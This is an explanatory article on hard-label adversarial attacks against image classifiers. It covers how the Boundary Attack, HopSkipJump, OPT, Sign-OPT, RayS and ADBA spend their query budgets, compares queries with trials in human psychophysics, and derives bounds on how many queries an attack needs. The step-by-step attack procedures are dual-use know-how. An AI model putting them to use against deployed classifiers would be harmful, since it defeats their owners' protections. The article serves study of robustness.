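# Query budgets of hard-label adversarial attacks compared with trial counts in human psychophysics

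## Adversarial examples, queries and psychophysical trials

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a well-known case in which a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call a procedure for making such images an attack. Some attacks require access to the model's inner workings, while others only require submitting images and reading the model's answers.

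Psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, has to work from responses alone. An experimenter cannot read an image's category from someone's neurons, so they present a stimulus, record the response and decide what to present next. In principle, a hard-label attack's search could be run on a person in the same way. Whether it could succeed depends largely on how many answers the search needs and how many a person can give.

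### What counts as an adversarial example

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, stored as a list of n numbers, and returns one class from a fixed list. For an attack that needs only a wrong answer, the definition that Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, give comes down to two conditions. Starting from an image x that the model classifies correctly, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

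f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker must change the label while keeping the change to the image, called the perturbation, within a limit ε. The model's decision boundary consists of the images at which its chosen class switches, so the attacker looks for a short step from the original image x that crosses it.

The double bars stand for a norm, or measure of size, and two norms are the most common in the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. As *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) explains, a limit under this norm means that no pixel's red, green or blue value may change by more than ±ε. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

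Consider a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size. With three colour values per pixel it holds 150,528 numbers, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker shifts every one of them up or down by 4/255, which is four steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. (The four networks that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared with people had all gone through training meant to make them withstand changes up to this limit.) The two sizes are

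- ℓ∞: 4/255 ≈ 0.016
- ℓ2: √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 388 × 0.0157 ≈ 6.1

Now suppose the attacker changes only one colour value in one pixel, from 0 to 1. This change has a norm of 1 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2. It is about 64 times larger than the first change under ℓ∞, but about six times smaller under ℓ2. A perturbation limit therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

Neither norm measures how much a change matters to a viewer. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large perturbations that left one network's answers correct, and paired each with random noise of the same ℓ2 size. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, a second, independently trained network still recognised about 49% of the images with the constructed perturbations but only about 15% of those with the noise. The second network was a stand-in for human viewers, so these percentages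 are not human accuracies. They do show that two changes of the same size can have very different effects depending on their direction (which pixel values go up and which go down).

Elsayed and colleagues point out that an adversarial example has to cause a mistake but that, contrary to what many people assume, the change need not be invisible, and models and people need not disagree about the image. If the definition included either requirement, no image could be adversarial for a person. In their experiment, they counted an answer as a mistake when it differed from the label people had given the unaltered image. They limited changes to 32 brightness steps, which is eight times the limit in the example above and noticeable on the screen. This way of counting mistakes works only if the change is too small to alter what the picture really shows, because if someone repainted a cat until everybody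 called it a dog, "dog" would no longer be a mistake.

### White-box, score-based and hard-label access

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model, and a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out the usual classes (NIST, 2025). In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small shift in each of the 150,528 input numbers makes an error more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, so the kind of output matters.

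A score-based attack uses the model's probabilities or similar scores. If a small change lowers the score for "panda" from 0.93 to 0.91, the attacker learns that the change helps, even though the label stays the same. In a hard-label attack, also called a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the chosen class. If that class is "panda" both before and after the change, the attacker cannot tell whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing. Labels typically change only at or near the decision boundary, as *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes, so a hard-label attacker has to work in that narrow region to learn much. This restriction is realistic, since commercial systems often withhold their scores deliberately because of privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label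 Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

A query is one input submitted to the model and the one answer the model returns. The query budget is the maximum number of queries an attacker may use on one image. The attack on that image fails if the attacker uses the whole budget without finding an image that meets both conditions above.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, f(x′) ≠ f(x), while a targeted attack must reach a class t chosen beforehand, f(x′) = t, which is harder. Yuan and colleagues took a starting image, picked a target class at random, and checked 200 points along a direction suggested by a picture from some other class, without requiring the change to be small. About 21% of such directions reached the target class on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.5% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. When the direction came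 from a picture of the target class itself, the ImageNet figure was still only about 10%.

### One trial with a person

The psychophysical counterpart of a query is a trial, in which the experimenter presents a stimulus once to a person, called the observer, and records one response. Many experiments use forced choice, in which the observer must pick one of a fixed set of answers and has to guess when unsure.

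In the trials that Elsayed and colleagues describe, the observer sits in a dimmed room, 61 cm from a screen, and looks at a cross in the middle of the screen for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. An image replaces the cross for 63 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short the visual processing of the image. The observer then presses one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog", within 2,200 milliseconds of the last mask. Answering quickly does not start the next trial sooner, so each trial takes about three to three and a half seconds and yields one choice between two options.

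Other experiments keep this basic form but change the details. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), observers chose from 16 categories, and each trial lasted 2.2 seconds: 300 milliseconds for the fixation mark, 200 for the image, 200 for the mask and 1,500 for the response. Reznik and colleagues set no time limit. Their online participants saw an image with two category names and clicked one of six buttons, which offered "certain", "hesitating" and "guessing" for each name. Such a response gives somewhat more information than a label alone, so it is slightly closer to score-based access, although three levels of confidence are far coarser than a probability. In some experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two altered versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, say, a cat.

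Experimenters often prefer forced choice to asking "Did you see it?" because people differ in how sure they need to be before they say yes. Psychophysicists call this the observer's criterion. If two people have equally good eyes, the more cautious one will look less sensitive. In *Are you sure?*, a faint spot of light appeared in one of two time intervals and the observer had to indicate which. Cautious and bold observers must both name an interval, so the criterion does not affect the measurement.

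### The psychometric function and the threshold

An observer may respond differently to the same stimulus on different trials, so experimenters collect repeated responses at several stimulus strengths and plot how often each response occurs. The psychometric function is the curve that gives the probability of a response at each strength. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, distinguish the true underlying function from the curve an experimenter fits to a limited number of responses.

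Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the curve in a general form:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · F(x; α, β).

Here x is the stimulus strength, a single number and no longer a whole image. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, where α sets the position of the rise and β its steepness. One common choice is the logistic function, F = 1/(1 + e^(−β(x − α))), which *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry* uses for the visibility of small spots of light. The guess rate γ is how often the observer is right when there is no signal. In forced choice it is one divided by the number of options, so 0.5 for two options and about 0.06 for sixteen. The lapse rate λ covers errors unrelated to the stimulus, as when the observer blinks or presses the wrong button.

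The threshold is the stimulus strength at which the curve reaches a chosen probability. Wichmann and Hill place it where F equals one half. With two options and a lapse rate of 2%, an observer at threshold is right 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 74% of the time, and many experimenters use 75%. With sixteen options and the same lapse rate, an observer at threshold is right about 52% of the time. The horizontal axis can show almost any quantity an experimenter can vary. For example, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from their observers on rails and found that, for black-and-white patterns viewed directly, people could on average make out detail up to 94 pixels per degree of visual angle.

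### A query as a trial

Perturbation size can also serve as the stimulus strength. Borji uses it this way, plotting accuracy against perturbation size for both people and models.

To make the match exact, fix an image x and a direction d and look only at the images x + r·d, where r says how far along the line one has gone. For a model, the boundary distance along this line is

g(d) = the smallest r > 0 at which f(x + r·d) ≠ f(x),

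and it is infinite if the label never changes. Liu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both build on this quantity. If d consists only of +1s and −1s, r is the ℓ∞ size of the change; if d has length 1, r is the ℓ2 size.

Psychophysicists have measured nearly the same quantity in people. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017), observers saw a photograph x and a distorted copy, x plus a multiple of a fixed direction, for one second each in random order, and indicated which looked more distorted. The threshold was the multiple at which they were right 75% of the time, which is a distance along one line in the space of images. These observers only had to notice a change, whereas an attack has to change the label, and people can notice a distortion long before it makes a cat look like a dog. The closer human counterpart of g(d) is the distance at which an observer choosing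 between "cat" and "dog" picks each half of the time.

| Hard-label attack on a model | Forced-choice experiment with a person |
|---|---|
| Query | Trial |
| Submitted image | Stimulus |
| Returned label | Recorded choice |
| Distance r along a line | Stimulus strength |
| Boundary distance along that line | Threshold |
| Query budget | Number of trials the observer can complete |

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) links hard-label attacks to psychophysics mathematically. Its attack is for classifiers whose answers to the same input can vary. The paper lists noisy human answers as one possible case, but its tests used machine classifiers. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line between an altered image and the original: e + (1 − 2e) · σ(s(x − z)), where x is the position on the line, σ is a logistic function, z is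 the centre, s is the steepness and e is the error rate at both ends. This is Wichmann and Hill's formula with the guess rate and the lapse rate both set to e. As s grows without limit and e goes to zero, the curve becomes a step at z, so a conventional hard-label model corresponds to an observer with an infinitely steep psychometric function and a lapse rate of zero.

The correspondence is weaker for the range of possible answers. An ImageNet classifier chooses among a thousand classes on every query, while an observer in a two-button task chooses between two. If an altered image of a cat starts to look like a fox, the observer still has to press "cat" or "dog", so the experimenter doesn't learn that it looked like a fox. Offering sixteen categories reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

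The two procedures also differ in what they have to find. The eigen-distortion experiment took its directions from models of vision before testing began, so the trials only had to locate a threshold along each one. An attacker usually starts without a good direction and must also find one. When no line is specified, the boundary distance of an image is the smallest value of g(d) over all directions d, and an image of 150,528 numbers can be changed in a great many directions.

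Simon-Gabriel and colleagues remark that hard-label attacks apply to "anything that can be queried often enough; in principle, even humans". The number of queries needed varies widely between attacks. Yuan and colleagues test theirs at budgets of 500 to 5,000 queries per image, while Liu and colleagues designed theirs for budgets below 100. At 2.2 to 3.5 seconds a trial, one observer would need three to five hours without a break to answer 5,000 queries about a single image, but less than six minutes to answer 100. Both figures assume that a human answer is as informative as a model's. But a person's answers are close to random near the boundary, where a hard-label attack makes most of its queries. A person can therefore be queried like a hard-label model, but it is much less clear how far the available budget would go.

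## How hard-label attacks spend their queries

A hard-label attacker has to use the returned labels both to measure the distance to the decision boundary along a given line and to find a line along which that distance is short.

Measuring the distance to the boundary along a line takes few queries because the attacker can use binary search. If the model labels the original image correctly and an altered copy wrongly, the boundary must lie somewhere between them. The attacker queries the image halfway between the two, keeps the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries shrink the interval to about a thousandth of its starting length, and twenty to about a millionth. Finding a good line is much harder because each answer rules out few of the possible directions. The main attacks differ mostly in how they divide their queries between these two tasks.

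### The Boundary Attack's random walk

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective hard-label attack on large image classifiers, the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label, however different it looks from the original, and gradually makes it more like the original. For an untargeted attack the starting image is random noise. For a targeted attack it is a picture that the model already assigns to the target class. Each step then has two parts:

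1. The attacker makes a small random change that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and queries the result. If the original label comes back, the attacker discards the change.
2. If the wrong label survives, the attacker moves the image slightly towards the original and queries again, keeping the move only if the label is still wrong.

The attacker adjusts the step sizes. Close up, the boundary looks nearly flat, so about half of all small sideways steps should stay on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attacker shortens them. The attacker also shortens the steps towards the original when too many fail, and stops once those steps are close to zero.

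On ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, Brendel and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 million queries per image for untargeted attacks that ran until they stopped improving, with no fixed perturbation limit. At 2.2 to 3.5 seconds a trial, a person would need roughly 730 to 1,170 hours to give that many answers. Most of those queries went into small final improvements, and the changes became almost invisible much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved towards a photograph of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian.

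The walk also wastes information. When a random change brings back the original label, the attacker learns something about where the boundary is, but discards it and draws another random change.

### HopSkipJump's loop

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the failed changes to use as well. Their attack, HopSkipJump, repeats a loop of three stages:

1. A binary search between the current altered image and the original finds a point very close to the boundary, just on the wrong-label side.
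2. The attacker adds many tiny random changes to that point, one per query, and combines the answers into an estimated direction. These queries are known as probes.
3. The attacker takes a step in that direction, halving its length until the resulting image has the wrong label.

The next binary search pulls the image back towards the original, usually to a point closer than the last one.

For the second stage, call the random changes u₁ to u_B, where B is the number of probes. Let φ be +1 for a probe that keeps the wrong label and −1 for a probe that brings the original label back. The estimated direction is

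v = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B) / B.

The attack multiplies each random change by φ, which is 1 if the change kept the wrong label and −1 if it did not, and adds up the results. The random parts largely cancel, leaving a direction that points away from the region of the original class. If the answers are lopsided, say 70 to 30, subtracting the average φ from each φ makes the estimate of this direction less noisy.

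The default settings make it possible to work out what a budget of 1,000 queries buys. For an image of n numbers and the ℓ2 norm, the binary search continues until the interval is n^(−3/2) of its starting length. With n = 150,528 that is about one part in 58 million, which takes 26 halvings. Round t uses 100√t probes. Five rounds, plus the binary search that ends the attack, therefore cost

- probes: 100 + 141 + 173 + 200 + 224 = 838
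- binary searches: 6 × 26 = 156
- step lengths: at least 5, one per round

The total is 999 queries, excluding the few needed to find a starting image. A sixth round would need another 245 probes. About 84% of the queries are used to find directions and 16% to locate the boundary. A budget of 100 queries would run out before the end of the first round. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the default tolerance is stricter, n^(−2), and each binary search takes 35 queries.

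The search has to be this precise because each probe is only 1/n as long as the current distance to the original image. A random change in so many dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary, so only about 1/√n of the probe's length moves the image towards or away from the boundary. If the starting point were farther from the boundary than this small movement, the model would give nearly all the probes the same label and the attacker would learn almost nothing.

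Such probes would be useless with a person. At an ℓ2 distance of 9.75, which is typical after 1,000 queries, a probe changes each colour value by less than a twenty-thousandth of one brightness step, so an ordinary screen would show the same picture every time. An experimenter would need far larger probes, but the guarantee Chen and colleagues prove for the estimate's accuracy weakens as probes grow, because the boundary is curved.

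HopSkipJump still improved greatly on the Boundary Attack's random walk. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet pictures, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians at the same query counts were 36.9, 32.0 and 2.7. A distance of 9.75 corresponds to changing every colour value by about six brightness steps.

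### OPT and Sign-OPT: searching over directions

Another family, ray-search attacks, keeps the original image fixed and looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with an attack called OPT, which searches for the direction d that minimises g(d), the distance to the boundary in that direction. Although the label changes abruptly at the boundary, g(d) usually changes smoothly as the direction turns, so an attacker can follow its slope downhill, as in ordinary numerical optimisation.

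To estimate the slope, the attacker turns the direction slightly by adding a small multiple β of a random vector u, and computes

(g(d + βu) − g(d)) / β.

If the result is negative, turning towards u brings the boundary closer. Cheng and colleagues averaged over 20 random vectors in each round. Each value of g requires its own binary search of tens of queries, so a single estimate takes hundreds. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the average ℓ2 distance was 6.98 after about 71,000 queries and 3.11 after about 237,000.

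A year later, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, found a way to skip most of those searches. The attacker already knows g(d), and queries the image at that same distance along the new direction:

x + g(d) · (d + βu) / ‖d + βu‖.

If the model returns the original label, the boundary is farther away in the new direction than in the old one, and if it returns a wrong label, the boundary is nearer. A single query therefore gives the sign of the change in g but not its size. Sign-OPT collects 200 signs, adds up the random vectors after reversing those that moved the boundary farther away, and turns the direction toward the sum. It then uses a few more queries to choose how far to turn and to measure the new boundary distance.

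The attacker can try 200 or more directions with roughly the number of queries OPT uses to measure 20 distances. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, Sign-OPT succeeded on 50% of images within 30,000 queries and 90% within 160,000, compared with 14% and 34% for OPT.

The saving makes the estimated direction less accurate, since a turn that brings the boundary much closer counts the same as one that barely helps. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, attribute Sign-OPT's inefficiency to this loss of accuracy. By their formula, 200 probes on an image of 150,528 numbers give an average alignment of about 0.03, where alignment is the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the best one (1 is perfect and 0 is a right angle). Combining the same answers more cleverly doesn't seem to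 help much. Cheng and colleagues also tried computing a direction consistent with all 200 signs at once, but this needed about as many queries as the simple sum.

### RayS and ADBA: flipping blocks of signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches only directions made of +1s and −1s, in which each colour value goes up or down by the same amount, instead of estimating slopes. White-box attacks under an ℓ∞ limit mostly produce changes of this kind, so the restriction loses little. It still leaves 2^n directions, far too many to try one by one.

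RayS therefore changes many signs together. It starts with +1 everywhere, which brightens the whole image, and then flips the signs one block at a time, starting with the entire image and moving on to each half, each quarter and so on. For each flip, the attacker makes one query at the shortest boundary distance found so far. If the query returns the original label, the attacker drops the flip because it cannot have brought the boundary closer. If the label is wrong, the attacker runs a binary search to measure the new, shorter distance.

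RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images within 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13 brightness steps). The successful attacks took a median of 296 queries and a mean of 574. An attack cannot have got past the stage with 256 blocks, each covering 588 colour values, by query 296, so a coarse pattern was enough for a typical image.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) noticed in *ADBA* that much of the remaining binary search is unnecessary, because an attacker choosing between two directions only needs to know which has the nearer boundary. Their attack flips two different blocks to make two candidate directions and queries both at the same distance. If only one image gets the wrong label, the attacker keeps its direction. If both do, the attacker tries a shorter distance, and if neither does, a longer one. But if neither candidate beats the current best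 direction in the first test, the attacker drops both.

Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary is nearer than the tested distance. If the two candidates are independent, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability is largest at a = ½, where it equals ½, so the best distance to test is the median of the likely boundary distances. At that distance, the attacker needs an average of two tests of two queries each, or four queries, compared with about ten for RayS's binary search.

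Tests on six networks supported this. The version that uses the median, ADBA-md, took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison. On ResNet-50 it needed 17% more rounds than the version that tests the midpoint, but it used fewer queries on average, 686 instead of 769. With untargeted attacks and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, both versions succeeded on about 90% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with about 80% for RayS.

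| Attack | Queries that locate the boundary | Queries that find a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | One for each trial move towards the original | One for each random sideways step |
| HopSkipJump (ℓ2, 150,528 numbers) | 26 per round | 100√t in round t, plus a few to set the step |
| OPT | Tens for each measured distance | No separate ones: it compares measured distances |
| Sign-OPT | One short search per round | 200 per round, plus a few to set the step |
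| RayS | About 10 for each flip that passes the check | One for each flip |
| ADBA-md | No separate ones | About 4 for each pair of flips |

### What scores add

A score-based attacker doesn't have to find the boundary, because the model's probabilities change everywhere. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) uses this in an attack based on evolution strategies, which improve a solution by testing random variations of it. The attacker makes two copies of the image, one with a random noise pattern added and one with the same pattern subtracted, and compares the target class's probability for each. The attacker then weights each pattern by this difference, which gives the size of the effect as well as its sign.

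In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, this method succeeded on 99.2% of images under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, with a mean of 24,780 queries. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 99.6% of images, with a mean of 4,910 queries. These counts are far higher than those for RayS, even though RayS sees only labels, because this attack was targeted.

A fairer comparison keeps the network, the goal and the limit fixed. In follow-up work, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 with three kinds of access:

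- all class probabilities: median 11,550 queries, 99.2% success
- only the top class and its probability: median 49,624 queries, 93.6% success
- only the top label: median 2.7 million queries, 90% success

Losing access to the scores raised the median number of queries more than 200-fold. With only labels, the attacker had to build a substitute score by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the target label appeared. This resembles measuring one point on a psychometric function, except that the attacker supplies the randomness. The attacker needs many queries to get a rough version of the score that a score-based attacker gets from a single query. Later hard-label attacks avoid this step, so the factor of 200 applies to this early design and not to hard-label attacks in general.

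With a large enough budget, a hard-label attack can do nearly as well as a score-based one. Chen and Gu compared RayS with Square Attack, a score-based method that places small square patches on the image at random. They ran both as untargeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries per image. The network's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 52.7% under Square Attack and to 54.0% under RayS. A white-box attack, which has full access to the network, lowered it only to 50.6%, so more queries would have made little difference for most of the images the network still classified correctly.

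Scores can even mislead. Some networks in the same tests, trained with newer kinds of protection, seemed much more robust than they were. One kept 69.0% accuracy under Square Attack and 75.3% under a white-box attack, but only 46.9% under RayS. Chen and Gu suggest that a score, unlike a boundary distance, doesn't always show how close an image is to an error. A network can assign the correct class the same probability for two images even though a rival class is about to overtake it in only one of them.

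### How the counts fell

The table follows untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 from the Boundary Attack to ADBA.

| Attack | Limit | Queries per image | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2, 3.0 | 160,000 | 41.6% | Cheng and colleagues |
| OPT | ℓ2, 3.0 | 160,000 | 34% | Cheng and colleagues |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2, 3.0 | 30,000 | 50% | Cheng and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2, 3.0 | 5,000 | More than half | Chen and colleagues |
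| RayS | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Median 296, at most 10,000 | 99.8% | Chen and Gu |
| ADBA-md | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Median 273, at most 10,000 | 99.3% | Wang and colleagues |

The trend is real, but the table exaggerates it, partly because the last two rows use a looser limit. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.05 produces an ℓ2 change of about 19, more than six times the limit in the other rows.

Results for the same attack also vary considerably between papers. Chen and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack reached a median ℓ2 distance of 2.71 on ResNet-50 after 20,000 queries, so it succeeded on more than half of the images at a limit of 3.0. In the Sign-OPT paper, it had not reached that success rate after 160,000 queries. HopSkipJump's designers report a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, yet Chen and Gu found that it succeeded on only 19.9% of images at a limit of 0.05 after 10,000. Researchers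 usually rerun older attacks to compare them with their own, and the results can depend on the code, the starting images and the sample of test images.

The number of queries also depends on the target's weights. When Wang and colleagues ran RayS on a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, its median rose from 296 queries to 721, although the norm, limit and budget were unchanged. On Inception-v3, the two papers report similar medians of 370 and 339. ADBA-md's median of 273 on ResNet-50 is therefore a much larger improvement than the table suggests.

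An average can also make a weak attack look better than it is, because these papers usually count queries only for images on which the attack succeeded. In Chen and Gu's test, HopSkipJump's median of 183 queries is lower than RayS's 296, but it covers only the easiest fifth of the images.

Later designs improved each part of the search. SurFree tests directions chosen by geometry, without first estimating a slope. CGBA searches for the boundary along a semicircle in a two-dimensional slice of image space, whereas earlier attacks searched along a straight line. Ma and colleagues returned to ray search and improved its direction estimates using surrogate models, which the attacker can inspect freely. Without a surrogate, the simpler of their two attacks amounts to Sign-OPT with probes at right angles to one another.

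ARS-OPT, the attack described in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, needs no surrogate. It makes better use of each estimate by adding momentum, a running record of earlier changes of direction. In each round, the attacker follows this momentum to a look-ahead direction and estimates the slope there, again from the signs of many probes. The attacker also measures the boundary distance at that direction and slightly beyond it, which restores some of the information about size that Sign-OPT gives up. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the error after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T². In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, ARS-OPT and its surrogate-assisted variant needed fewer queries than 13 earlier attacks.

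By 2026, Liu and colleagues were designing untargeted attacks for budgets below 100 queries. Targeted attacks still need many more. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance for a randomly chosen target class was 72.0 after 1,000 queries, 38.8 after 5,000 and 11.0 after 20,000. The untargeted version got below 11.0 within 1,000 queries. A person would need about 12 to 19 hours without a break to complete 20,000 trials, all on one picture. Chen and colleagues think part of the difference arises because the targeted search starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class and can get stuck far from the nearest solution.

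## Why the number of queries grows with the number of pixels

For a 224 × 224 colour image, the direction that reaches the decision boundary fastest is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a hard-label attacker gets only a yes or a no from each query. If the boundary is flat, geometry determines how closely the attacker's estimate can align with that direction after a given number of queries, and how closely it needs to align for the attack to work. Below, n is the number of colour values in the image, as before, and q is the number of queries.

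### Alignment from random probes

Suppose the attacker has found a point on a flat boundary, and let w be the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. The attacker adds a random change u, with n independent standard normal components, and queries the result. The label depends only on whether u leans towards w or away from it. As in HopSkipJump, the attacker repeats this, reverses the changes that lean away, and then adds up all the changes.

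- Along w, every contribution is now positive, with an average size of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. After q probes the sum is about 0.80q.
- Along any direction at right angles to w, the contributions are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel and leave a sum of about √q. But there are n − 1 such directions, and together they have a length of about √(qn).

The alignment is the length along w divided by the total length:

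cos ≈ 0.80q / √((0.80q)² + qn) = 1 / √(1 + πn/(2q)).

This formula is the noise-free case of a more general one that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive, which allows for noisy answers. They prove that it holds when the numbers of probes and dimensions are both large, and they compare it with simulations that use between 10 and 10,000 of each. For 200 probes, it gives the alignment of 0.03 that Ma and colleagues calculated for Sign-OPT.

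When q is much smaller than n, the formula reduces to cos² ≈ 0.64q/n. Doubling the alignment therefore takes four times as many queries, and an image with twice as many colour values needs twice as many queries for the same alignment. At n = 150,528, by the full formula, getting within 45 degrees of w (an alignment of 0.71) would take about 236,000 queries.

### A ceiling for any strategy

Random probes look wasteful, because the attacker could choose each question in the light of the earlier answers. A counting argument limits how much this can help. A series of q yes/no answers can come out in at most 2^q ways, so under any fixed strategy, adaptive or not, the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q directions. The share of all directions that have an alignment of at least c with a given one is roughly (1 − c²)^(n/2). The 2^q final directions can only serve for every possible w if these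 shares add up to at least 1, which requires

c² ≤ 1 − 2^(−2q/n).

For 1,000 queries, c² is at most 0.0092 and the alignment at most 0.096.

Information theorists know this limit from data compression. In *TurboQuant*, Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) state that an estimate of a random direction in n dimensions from B bits has an average squared error of at least 2^(−2B/n). A guess with average alignment c, scaled to the best length, has an error of 1 − c², so this bound sets the same ceiling on average alignment. In *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization*, Ann, Lee and Oh (2026) found a flaw in the proof. Unit vectors in n dimensions form a surface of only n − 1 dimensions, so the entropy that Zandieh and colleagues used isn't finite. The corrected bound raises the ceiling for 1,000 queries from 0.0957 to 0.0962. A related bound in *Query-Dependent Reading for Quantized Inner-Product Estimation*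 (2026) holds for any observation, including answers to questions chosen one at a time.

| Queries | Alignment from random probes | Ceiling for any strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | Above 0.999 |

At small alignments, c² can reach at most about 1.39q/n, compared with 0.64q/n for random probes, so better-chosen queries can reduce the number needed by a factor of at most π ln 2 ≈ 2.2. This is consistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who gained almost nothing by replacing Sign-OPT's simple sum with a direction consistent with all 200 answers. The possible reduction is larger when the attacker needs a more accurate direction, rising to a factor of 2.5 at an alignment of 0.5 and 5.6 at 0.9.

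Even the factor of 2.2 may be unachievable. Ann and colleagues show that an ideal code comes very close to their bound when it has many bits per dimension. But such a code can use any yes/no question about w, including whether w is in an arbitrary list of directions, while an attacker can only ask which side of the boundary an image is on.

The ceiling assumes that each answer carries at most one bit and that the attacker knows nothing about w beforehand. The first assumption roughly holds close to a boundary between two classes, where nearly every query returns one of those two labels, although a label from a thousand classes could in principle carry about ten bits. The second assumption fails in practice, as described below.

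### How much alignment an attack needs

An alignment of 0.065 is almost a right angle (86 degrees), yet it can be enough. If a flat boundary lies at distance D from the original image, a change of ℓ2 length R with alignment c moves the image a distance cR towards it. The change crosses the boundary if c is at least D/R. Rearranging the formula for random probes gives the number of queries:

q ≈ (πn/2) · c²/(1 − c²), with c = D/R.

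Changing every colour value by 0.05 gives R ≈ 19.4. A boundary at D = 0.5 then requires an alignment of 0.026, which takes about 160 queries. A boundary at D = 3 requires an alignment of 0.155, which takes about 5,800 queries.

These figures assume the attacker may make any change of length 19.4, even one that alters some values by much more than 0.05. The stricter ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 rules out such changes. To use that limit fully, the attacker has to keep only the signs of the estimated direction and move every value by ±0.05. Keeping only the signs lowers the alignment to 0.80 of what it was, so the counts rise to about 250 and 9,200.

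The value of D is therefore crucial, and it seems to be small for standard networks. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports 50% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 under ℓ2 perturbations of at most 1 × 10⁻⁷. This limit only makes sense as a mean squared change per colour value, because a length of 10⁻⁷ would be far below one brightness step in a single value. Multiplying the limit by the number of colour values, 150,528, and taking the square root gives D ≈ 0.12.

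Boundary distances along random directions give a similar value. Starting from Gaussian noise, Liu and colleagues reached ResNet-50's boundary at a median ℓ2 distance of 46.7. A random direction typically has an alignment of about 1/√n, or 1/388, so a flat boundary crossed at 46.7 would lie about 46.7/388 ≈ 0.12 from the original. The close match is partly luck, since half of all random directions lead away from a flat boundary and pixel values can't go beyond black or white.

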